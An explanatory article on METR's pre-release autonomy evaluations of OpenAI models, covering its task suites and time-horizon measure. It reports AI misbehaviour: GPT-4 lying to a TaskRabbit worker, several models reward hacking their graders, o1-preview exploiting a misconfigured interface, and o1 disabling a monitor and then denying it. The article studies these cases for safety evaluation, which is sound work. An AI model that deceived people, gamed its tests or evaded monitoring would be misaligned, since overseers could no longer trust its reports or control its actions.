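# METR's pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI models, from o1 to GPT-5

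## What is METR, and which OpenAI models did it test?

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Between September 2024 and August 2025, it published five reports covering seven OpenAI models: o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, GPT-4.5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. OpenAI gave METR access to each model before its public release. METR tested each one on tasks in areas such as software engineering and AI research, looking for signs that it could act independently enough to cause a catastrophe.

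OpenAI was not obliged to give METR access to its models. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, METR's founder said that outside evaluators had no mandate for access of any kind. What METR could learn depended on what OpenAI chose to share and when. The five reports are therefore evidence about both the models and how far an outside group can check a company's models when it works by invitation.

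### Origins and funding

Beth Barnes founded METR and runs it. She previously worked at DeepMind on forecasting the progress of deep learning, and at OpenAI, where, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*, her work included checking code-writing models for misalignment before release. She left OpenAI in the summer of 2022. She told TIME (*Beth Barnes*, 2024) that she left partly because she wanted to speak directly with policymakers and other AI companies without a communications department having strong opinions about it.

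She went to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. She and Christiano worked on what a careful AI company should test for and commit to doing about the results. This work grew into a team called ARC Evals. According to METR, the team announced its split from ARC in September 2023 and took its present name that December, so OpenAI's account of the GPT-4 test, written in March 2023, refers to ARC throughout. Outside the field, METR is best known for a chart of its "time horizon" measure, which tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2026) compared it to Moore's Law.

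Donations pay for nearly all of this. The first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research institute RAND, with about $17 million going to METR. Other supporters, according to METR, include individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body. A technical assistance contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of METR's income.

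METR takes no money from AI companies, turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, and doesn't charge for its evaluations. It does accept large amounts of free access to the companies' models, both for evaluations and for its other research. It also relies on OpenAI for access to OpenAI's models before release, which it cannot get elsewhere. Barnes held OpenAI equity from her time there, but told Filan that she had sold all of it in 2023, before any of the five reports.

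### Models, agents and system cards

A language model on its own only produces text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the two stages in which OpenAI trains its GPT models. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text from the internet, and reinforcement learning then shifts it towards answers that human raters prefer. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is a model of this type. It can take in sound and images as well as text, and it starts answering a user's question straight away.

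o1 works through the problem first. OpenAI used further reinforcement learning to train it to write out a long stretch of working, in which it can split a problem into parts, try an approach, find a mistake and go back. The answer comes only after that. This working is the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A user can get something similar from an older model by asking it to think step by step, but o1 does it without the request, and spends much more computation on it. Models that work this way go by the name of reasoning models. For a safety tester the trace has a second use, because it may show why a model did what it did. In March 2025 METR published an argument for keeping such reasoning legible and faithful, meaning that people can read it and that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

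A model needs software around it, usually called a scaffold, to do anything beyond producing text. The scaffold gives the model a task. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This continues until the model submits an answer or runs out of time or budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and a web browser among the tools a scaffold can supply. A model set up like this is an agent, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as an AI that makes plans, adapts over many uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings with "little to no human oversight".

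All of METR's reports on OpenAI's models concern agents in this sense, which makes poor scores hard to interpret. A poor score may reflect a weak model, a clumsy scaffold or a badly worded instruction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that a test can show that an ability is present much more easily than it can show that one is absent.

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its developer releases it to the public. A company that learns of a dangerous ability at this stage can still add safeguards or hold the model back. But the model is often still changing before release. Developers save versions of it during training, called checkpoints. GPT-4, for example, finished its main training in August 2022, and OpenAI kept adjusting it until the launch in March 2023. An evaluator who receives an early checkpoint may be testing a weaker model than the one the public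 later gets.

Developers usually publish the results in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. It is called a "system" card because OpenAI's card for GPT-4 also covered the precautions around the model, such as usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. A card often describes outside testers' work in a few paragraphs, which the developer writes or edits. METR has also published longer reports of its own.

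### What METR looks for, and what it leaves to others

METR's early work centred on the ability of AI agents to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges in the wild. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls this "autonomous replication and adaptation". By 2024 METR was also concerned with the ability to do AI research, since a model that can improve AI systems might speed up the arrival of more dangerous ones.

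Barnes told Filan that METR tests for these abilities because it looks for the earliest way a model could do great damage, which may not be the most likely way. A model that runs only where its developer has put it, shares no memory between its copies and can be switched off would need extraordinary skill at some particular thing to cause a disaster. It would need much less skill if it could take over computers, leave notes for its other copies and build up money. The ability to operate without constraints should therefore become dangerous sooner, and a test for it should give earlier warning.

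Her other reason was that other tests begin to lose their value once a model can act autonomously. An evaluator has perhaps a few weeks and a modest budget to find out whether a model can, say, help design a biological weapon. A model that can earn money and run many copies of itself can put far more effort into that question than the evaluator did, so an earlier negative result is no longer very reassuring.

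This is a good argument for where to start, but Barnes acknowledged that it leaves a gap. A specialised model such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might let a person build a much worse bioweapon even if the model had no autonomy. METR was "totally not covering that", she said, and she hoped that others were. She left chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to groups with more expertise in them. She thought persuasion was hard to test, because experiments on people are slow and expensive. She also thought it was unlikely to lead to the worst outcomes before models can plan and gather resources. RAND's work in the Canary project concentrates on misuse, meaning harm that people do with an AI system's help.

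OpenAI covers several of these areas itself under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding whether to release a model. In 2024 the framework had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. For GPT-4o, OpenAI measured persuasion by surveying more than 3,800 people, and wrote its biology questions with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. METR's work bears mainly on model autonomy, so a reassuring METR report is no evidence either way about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

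### The earlier tests: GPT-4 and GPT-4o

METR first tested an unreleased OpenAI model, GPT-4, while the team was still part of ARC. OpenAI had invited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in the model, and it gave ARC early access to several versions as part of that exercise. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple scaffold that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down.

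The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own.

In one famous episode, GPT-4 sent a TaskRabbit worker a request to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was a person with a vision impairment. Before replying, the model wrote out reasoning, at the testers' prompting, which included that it should not reveal that it was a robot. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie in the middle of a task. It is much weaker evidence of independent scheming, because the researchers had to give the model a hint about how to get round the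 CAPTCHA, as TIME reported.

ARC's access was limited in two major ways. It could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks being tested), which might have brought out more ability. It also never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. Both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that ARC would need to address both limits before anyone could reliably judge the released model. METR has since been blunter, asking people in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* not to regard it as having "audited" GPT-4. It described the work as an informal pilot or a research collaboration, without the access that a proper evaluation needs.

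METR tested GPT-4o on better tasks than it had used before, though the timing was worse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), METR ran a simple agent on 86 tasks from 31 families in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general research and computer use. METR chose tasks that a model would need to be able to do before it could spread by itself or speed up AI research, and compared the agent's performance with that of people working under different time limits. It found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4.

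But METR did this work after OpenAI had released the text version of the model, so the findings could not have influenced that release. Other outsiders had access earlier. More than 100 external testers worked with versions of GPT-4o at various stages, starting in early March 2024.

OpenAI also ran its own autonomy tests on GPT-4o, including some machine learning tasks written by METR, on which the model succeeded in none of ten attempts. On OpenAI's replication tasks it scored zero across 100 trials, although the automatic grader wrongly passed a few attempts. In one of these, which a person caught by reading through the attempt, the model had set up a web server with the right interface but had not used a language model to produce the answers, as the task required.

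### The five reports

METR published its report on o1-preview five weeks after its report on GPT-4o. According to METR, the o1-preview report also covered the smaller o1-mini. METR published the remaining reports over the next eleven months.

| METR's report | Models | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | OpenAI's first reasoning models: an early release of o1, and a smaller and cheaper model |
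| 31 January 2025 | o1 | The full model; OpenAI's system card had already summarised METR's test in December 2024 |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | A larger model of the older type, which answers without a reasoning trace |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Successors to o1 and to the smaller models in its line |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | The successor to o3 |

The January 2025 report also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Each of the other four reports came out the same day as the OpenAI model it covered.

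METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and labels every report on an OpenAI model as a partnership with the developer. Three reports on Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, are labeled "no company involvement". Since GPT-5, METR has also published reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026).

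## How does METR measure what a model can do?

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and works out the length of task the agent can handle, measured by how long people take. An ordinary benchmark score, such as 60% of questions right, gives little idea of how dangerous a model is. In a talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes explained that METR wanted a scale whose values would show how worrying a model was and when its developer needed safeguards. She felt fairly comfortable about models that can't do what a person can do in a day, because a model that can't pursue a goal coherently for that long would struggle to carry out any of the threats METR has in mind.

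METR changed its calculation in 2025, so its scores for o1-preview and GPT-5 are not on the same scale.

### The 2024 task suite

METR's suite for o1-preview had 77 tasks, one of which METR later dropped because of a scoring error. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes how the remaining 76 worked. They belonged to 30 families, or groups of tasks with a similar setup and scoring system. A web-hacking family, for example, might include two kinds of attack on a website. METR revised the suite over time, so it differs from the one it used on GPT-4o.

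The tasks covered cyberattacks, AI research, software engineering and the skills an agent would need to copy itself and adapt. Each took people between five minutes and eight hours, though few took more than four. METR deliberately made the tasks easier than real autonomous cybercrime or AI research, so an agent that failed them was unlikely to be dangerous, but passing them did not show that an agent was dangerous.

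METR began by hiring experts to do the tasks. Most had to pass a test in their field first. They worked in the same virtual machine the agent would use, a simulated computer that METR could wipe and restart. They could use the web but not language models. Twelve tasks needed expertise that these people lacked, so METR estimated how long those would take an expert, using less rigorous trial runs for three of them.

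METR then adjusted the agent's scaffold on a separate development set of seven task families, to avoid tailoring the agent to the test. The scaffold for DeepSeek-V3, a version of Triframe, had the model write a plan and propose six possible next commands, three based on the plan and three ignoring it. The model rated each command twice, and the scaffold ran the one with the highest average rating. Each attempt was limited to ten hours and two million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. METR used different scaffolds for other models if it found that these suited them better.

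METR usually ran a model at least five times on each task. A program scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and METR counted 0.8 or more as a success.

In 2024 METR compared a model's overall score with what people could achieve in a fixed time. Someone with a one-hour limit will finish few tasks that normally take several hours, so the human score rises with the time limit. In her talk, Barnes showed a chart of models' scores with lines marking the human scores at different time limits, so a reader could see which one a model had reached.

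This comparison is easy to understand, but it uses total scores, so an agent could match people given an hour while failing some ten-minute tasks and passing some four-hour ones.

### RE-Bench

The general suite gave little information about how well models could do hard AI research, so METR built a smaller set of tasks to measure that. Barnes's talk described an early version, which METR had already tried on o1-preview. In each task, the model tries to get the best possible result on some measure, such as the speed of a program. METR often added an unusual condition so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. One task was to build a language model without using division or exponentiation, which the standard designs rely on.

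These tasks became RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark). It has seven tasks, and METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts at them from 61 people with professional machine learning experience. People could use language models on this suite. According to METR, each task comes with a working but mediocre solution, which scores 0. A solution that an expert developed over much longer than eight hours scores 1. People averaged 0.64 after eight hours.

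An agent's score on RE-Bench depends heavily on how it spends its time. Barnes showed two charts, one she would use to reassure people and one she would use to scare them. In the first, an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made quick progress and then levelled off, while people started slowly and kept improving. In the second, an agent running a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet split the eight hours into separate 30-minute attempts and kept the best. The newer model made some difference, but splitting the time made much more, and the score kept rising as the number of attempts increased.

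Barnes was unsure how fair this "best-of-k" method was. It suits problems with a clear score, where a failed attempt does no harm and the agent can start again. An agent trying to evade shutdown in the real world would not be able to start again after failing. AI research is harder to judge, because people could organise the work so that frequent failures did little harm. METR left one of the seven tasks out of its best-of-k results for DeepSeek-V3 because an agent could do well on it by guessing numbers and getting lucky.

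### The 50% time horizon

In March 2025 METR introduced the measure it later used for GPT-5, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The paper's 170 tasks come from three sets.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
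| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a small language model whose internal representations of words are scrambled |

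METR wrote the short SWAA tasks so that it could include old models such as GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), which fail every task that takes a person more than a minute.

METR paid people bonuses for completing HCAST tasks and for finishing faster than others, and recorded their screens to prevent cheating. Of about 460 attempts, 286 were successful and valid. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which is less sensitive to a single very slow attempt than the ordinary mean. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks that had no successful human attempt.

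These times may be too short for hard tasks, because they leave out the people who failed. They may also be too long, because METR's contractors started each task with no background. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A "two-hour task" is therefore best understood as two hours' work for a competent newcomer.

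Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. On RE-Bench, a pass means at least matching the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR then fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, increasing *t* from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as increasing it from four to eight.

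METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that twenty similar tasks don't dominate the result. Once it has the curve, it can find the task length for any success rate *q*. METR (2026) gives the expression, which uses natural logarithms:

$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80% success rate, the part in brackets is one quarter.

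For example, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 26 minutes. These two figures can be used to predict its success rate at other task lengths. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds are 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%. Going from 26 minutes to 137 minutes takes 2.4 doublings, so GPT-5's log-odds fall by about 0.58 each time the task doubles in length.

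| Task length | Doublings from 2h17m | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3.19 shorter | 1.84 | 86% |
| 26 minutes | 2.40 shorter | 1.39 | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1.81 longer | −1.05 | 26% |

The 86% and 26% are a reconstruction from METR's two points, and GPT-5's actual results at those lengths may differ. If they are roughly right, a model with a horizon of over two hours would still fail about one in seven tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and would finish about a quarter of those that take a full working day.

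A model with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which kinds of task GPT-5 could do would find it much more reliable than its average success rate implies.

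The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

The time horizon also doesn't carry over directly to other kinds of work. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had only 3.2 of these features, whereas they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered agents' success rate on HCAST by roughly 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. The horizon therefore probably overstates how well agents would do at ordinary professional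 work, though Kwa and colleagues found that agents were improving at similar rates on the messier and cleaner tasks.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

METR's intervals are wide mainly because it has few tasks, especially long ones. Only 14 of the 170 took people eight hours or more. To see how much the choice of tasks matters, METR randomly resamples its task families, then the tasks in each family, then the agent's attempts, and fits the curve again, repeating this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which often runs from half the estimate to double it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released three months after GPT-5, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

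Comparisons between models on the same suite are more trustworthy than the individual horizon estimates, because much of the error cancels out. If METR happened to choose unusually easy eight-hour tasks, for example, every model's horizon would be too high.

The published intervals leave out some errors, such as the variation in how long people take to do a task. METR estimated that only 80% of individual human attempts came within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length. The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizon. When METR changed all of the failures by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. Failures on very easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks.

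METR also found that its own fitting method mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which had slightly flattened all the curves. Fixing this in March 2026 lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Changing the tasks can matter even more. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and o3's rose from 94 to 121. The original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5.

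At the same time, METR changed the software that runs the tests. This had a smaller effect overall, although o3's horizon on the old tasks dropped from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software.

Scores from different versions therefore can't go on the same chart without adjustment. For GPT-5, the figure to compare with models METR tested on the new suite is 214 minutes, though it predates the March correction. METR's estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131 days on the new suite.

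The new version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR has human completion times for only five of them and estimated the rest. But in a progress report the next month, METR (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models could do all but a few of its tasks. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

### What happens when a model cheats

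Automatic scoring lets METR run more than a thousand attempts on a model, but models can exploit it. METR's Neev Parikh described an early case in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview about RE-Bench on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. An agent altered the reference model that came with the task and submitted a copy, rather than training a model. The submission met the formal criteria with a training time of zero.

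A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. METR's usual policy is to count a clear case as a failure.

How METR scores cheating can change its estimate substantially, as the test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed. METR used GPT-5 to check 385 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for signs of cheating. GPT-5 flagged 27, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them, about 4% of all attempts. Counting those 14 as failures rather than successes lowered the 50% horizon from about 3 hours 50 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes.

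One likely reason is that cheating is concentrated on long tasks, where METR has the least data. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that in METR's tests of o3, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench.

Some failures are also spurious, meaning that something fixable stops an agent that might otherwise succeed. METR found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Excluding them raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting the cheating as success raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the headline figure. METR still considered that far below a dangerous level, so it mattered little which scoring rule was right.

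When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended mostly on the choice of rule. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR thought the wording of its prompts and instructions might have affected how often the model cheated.

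METR calculated the horizon in three ways. Its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. This may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, but this credits the model with work it never did. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but left no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

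METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research, but it had to base this conclusion on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI provided.

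## What did METR find in o1-preview and o1?

METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did about as well on its tasks as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model it had tested, and that an early version of o1 did somewhat better. Neither result was alarming, but METR warned that most of the failures it saw in each of the three models looked fixable, so it couldn't say how well the models might do once people learned to use them properly.

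### o1-preview and o1-mini

METR had two weeks with these models before their release and started with a simple scaffold, in which they performed poorly. OpenAI (2024) reports in the system card for the two models that they struggled to use tools and respond to feedback from the environment, and that o1-preview scored below public models on METR's general task suite. An agent has to do both at every step, using tools and responding to feedback, so it can fail a task it understands if it gets the format of a command wrong or ignores an error message.

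However, METR thought the models were better than public models at writing a piece of code in one go, making a sensible plan, and giving advice or suggesting corrections. It therefore changed the scaffold to make more use of these strengths. METR calls this "elicitation", which means modifying the scaffold to give an agent the best chance of completing the tasks.

In one change, METR had o1-preview or o1-mini advise another model, so that the reasoning model could contribute its planning without handling every tool itself. In another, the agent chose among several options at each step, which made one bad command less likely to ruin an attempt. With these changes, the agents performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in METR's ordinary scaffold. METR concluded that the two models did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, though it could not confidently put an upper limit on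 their abilities.

METR also tried the changes it made to the o1-preview agent on other models, where the effects were smaller and mixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agent was not tuned, would therefore probably not have pulled far ahead with the same changes. The results also suggest that the changes corrected a weakness particular to o1-preview, since a scaffold that simply made the tasks easier should have helped every model.

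Scores from the agents in which o1-preview advised another model are harder to interpret, because they partly reflect the other model's abilities. They are good evidence of what somebody could build with o1-preview, which matters most for safety, but weaker evidence of what o1-preview could do by itself.

METR also tried o1-preview on seven AI research tasks, an early version of RE-Bench. The adapted agent made non-trivial progress on two. It did somewhat worse than the best public model, but the comparison is imprecise because METR had problems with the speed of its API access to o1-preview.

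METR believed that all of these results understated what the models could do. It expected them to perform better with more computation during a task or a small amount of fine-tuning. It thought that only a small proportion of the o1-preview agent's remaining failures reflected fundamental limitations of the model.

In OpenAI's own tests, o1-preview and o1-mini similarly did well on many of the component steps of its replication tasks but failed the main tasks. These tasks include loading an open-source language model onto a server and building a copy of OpenAI's programming interface. The automatic grader passed a few attempts at the main tasks, but people who read through them found that the models had left major parts undone without saying so. In several attempts, the agent had used an easier language model than the one the task called for.

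An episode in one of OpenAI's hacking tests helps explain why METR was reluctant to name an upper limit. OpenAI was testing a version of o1-preview that had not had its final safety training. The model's task was to break into a program on another simulated machine and find a hidden piece of text. Because of a bug, that machine never started. The model scanned the network and found that a configuration mistake had left open the interface that controlled the test machines. After briefly trying to work out why the target was broken, it started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the hidden text.

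OpenAI considered this benign and the kind of troubleshooting it would expect from a model. It also acknowledged elements of power seeking in the behaviour, because the model gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. A model that can improvise like this is clearly capable of some sophisticated agentic work, even if it fails many simpler tasks because it mishandles its tools.

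### o1

METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 than the one OpenAI released, with similar results. In the simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a public model. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having the agent choose among six options at each step. OpenAI (2024) reports in the o1 system card that the adapted agent did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the simple scaffold. The adapted agent performed about as well as people given two hours per task.

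METR was still comparing total scores, so the result doesn't mean that o1 could do most tasks that take a person two hours. o1's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also less certain than its improvement over its own first score, because METR had adapted the scaffold to o1.

METR was impressed by the model's reasoning and problem-solving. o1 succeeded on a task from the "env_scientist" family, in which the agent must work out the hidden rules of a complex environment through observation and experiments. METR had never seen a public model succeed on this task. A single success doesn't show that o1 is reliable, but it does show that o1 has the ability, even if it fails elsewhere.

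Even in the adapted scaffold, many of o1's failures looked spurious. METR estimated that about 70% of all the failures it observed were of this kind, including failures to use the provided tools correctly.

### Why o1 failed

For METR's time horizon study of March 2025, Kwa and colleagues assigned a single cause to each of 32 failed attempts by o1 and 31 by a November 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
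|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Mistakes in mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up on the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 often got stuck, for example by repeatedly running a command that produced an error. o1 rarely did this. Half of its failures came from giving up early, which covers submitting either a nonsensical answer or an unchecked solution. The agent often had not yet looked at all the code or information it needed. Kwa and colleagues thought this might be a quirk of o1, or might be because o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did.

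These categories don't correspond exactly to METR's 70% estimate. Giving up early shows why it is hard to say which failures are spurious. In one sense it is a real weakness, since an agent operating alone would have nobody to send it back to work. But it may also be easy to correct, because a scaffold can refuse to accept an answer until the agent has spent a certain amount of time on the task. If a simple rule like this turns many failures into successes, the original score was a poor measure of how dangerous the model would be when used by someone who thought of the rule.

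o1's trouble with tools also persisted. Kwa and colleagues still had to use a different scaffold for o1-preview and o1 than for most other models, because the two seemed to struggle with tool use, with responding to feedback, and with acting as agents generally. Even so, o1 could complete some tasks that take people more than four hours, and its time horizon was above the long-run trend.

### Why METR didn't treat the scores as an upper limit

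METR's scores are lower limits on what the models could do, because a model that failed a task might have succeeded with a different scaffold, prompt or budget. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper limit on what the model can do, one that will hold even after the public has had months to work with it.

METR gave four reasons for thinking that its score for o1 was not a good upper limit:

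- Its first efforts to adapt the scaffold had already produced a significant increase in performance, so further work might produce more.
- About 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious.
- It lacked information about o1's training, including the formats in which the model had learned to use tools.
- The model's reasoning seemed impressive, and it had solved a task that no public model had.

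An invented example shows how much the second reason matters. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and 70% of its 60 failures are spurious. Then 42 attempts failed for fixable reasons and 18 failed because the model wasn't good enough. The agent succeeded in 40 of the 58 attempts that had no fixable problem, or 69%. If the other 42 would have succeeded at the same rate without those problems, 69% is a better estimate of the model's ability than 40%.

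If another agent also succeeds in 40 attempts but only 10% of its failures are spurious, fixing those 6 failures can hardly change its score.

| | 10% of failures spurious | 70% of failures spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 40% | 40% |
| Half of the spurious problems fixed | 41% | 54% |
| All of them fixed | 43% | 69% |
| All of them fixed, and every one of those attempts succeeds | 46% | 82% |

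The middle two rows assume that a repaired attempt succeeds as often as an attempt without such a problem. This is probably too optimistic, because a long task gives an agent more chances both to misuse a tool and to fail for some other reason after that problem is fixed.

Both agents have the same measured score, but if a developer had decided that a score of 60% would be dangerous, the agent with few spurious failures would be well below that threshold, while the agent with many could be above or below it. The table includes only the effect of removing spurious failures. Fine-tuning or a larger budget could also help with genuine failures.

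OpenAI similarly states in the o1 system card that its own tests "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks", because other prompts, longer attempts, fine-tuning or different scaffolds might bring out more. On OpenAI's hacking challenges, o1 solved 13% of the university-level tasks within 12 attempts, while o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

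OpenAI still had to rate o1's risk. Its internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence under the Preparedness Framework, rated o1 as low risk for model autonomy and cybersecurity, and medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It gave o1-preview and o1-mini the same ratings.

Uncertainty about o1's skill as an agent also affected the conclusions of Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. Apollo gave o1 a goal that conflicted with its developer's wishes and strongly instructed it to pursue that goal. o1 tried to switch off a monitoring system in 5% of the tests that gave it the opportunity. When Apollo later questioned it about its misbehaviour, it nearly always denied it or made up an explanation. Apollo thought that a catastrophe was unlikely because o1 didn't seem capable enough as an agent, though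 its tests weren't designed to assess this directly. METR did test o1's skill as an agent directly, but couldn't put an upper limit on it.

### The US and British governments' test

Two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Safety Institute, jointly tested a version of o1 before its release. Like METR, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report problems with how the model called tools and formatted its output. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They then ran the tests, worked on the remaining bugs, and ran the tests again. Since different teams had the same problems, METR's scaffold was probably not the main cause.

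The results were mixed. The table compares o1 with o1-preview and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking challenges. MLAgentBench is a set of machine learning problems, scored so that a simple starting solution gets 0% and the best human result gets 100%. The last four rows cover the UK institute's tasks in software, machine learning and general reasoning.

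| Test | Measure | o1 | o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Average over all attempts | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| | Solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% | 35% |
| MLAgentBench | Average score | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| | Best score in ten attempts | 81% | 78% | 73% |
| UK tasks under an hour | Average over all attempts | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| | Solved at least once in up to ten attempts | 84% | 80% | 81% |
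| UK tasks of an hour or more | Average over all attempts | 12% | 7% | 22% |
| | Solved at least once in ten attempts | 50% | 33% | 50% |

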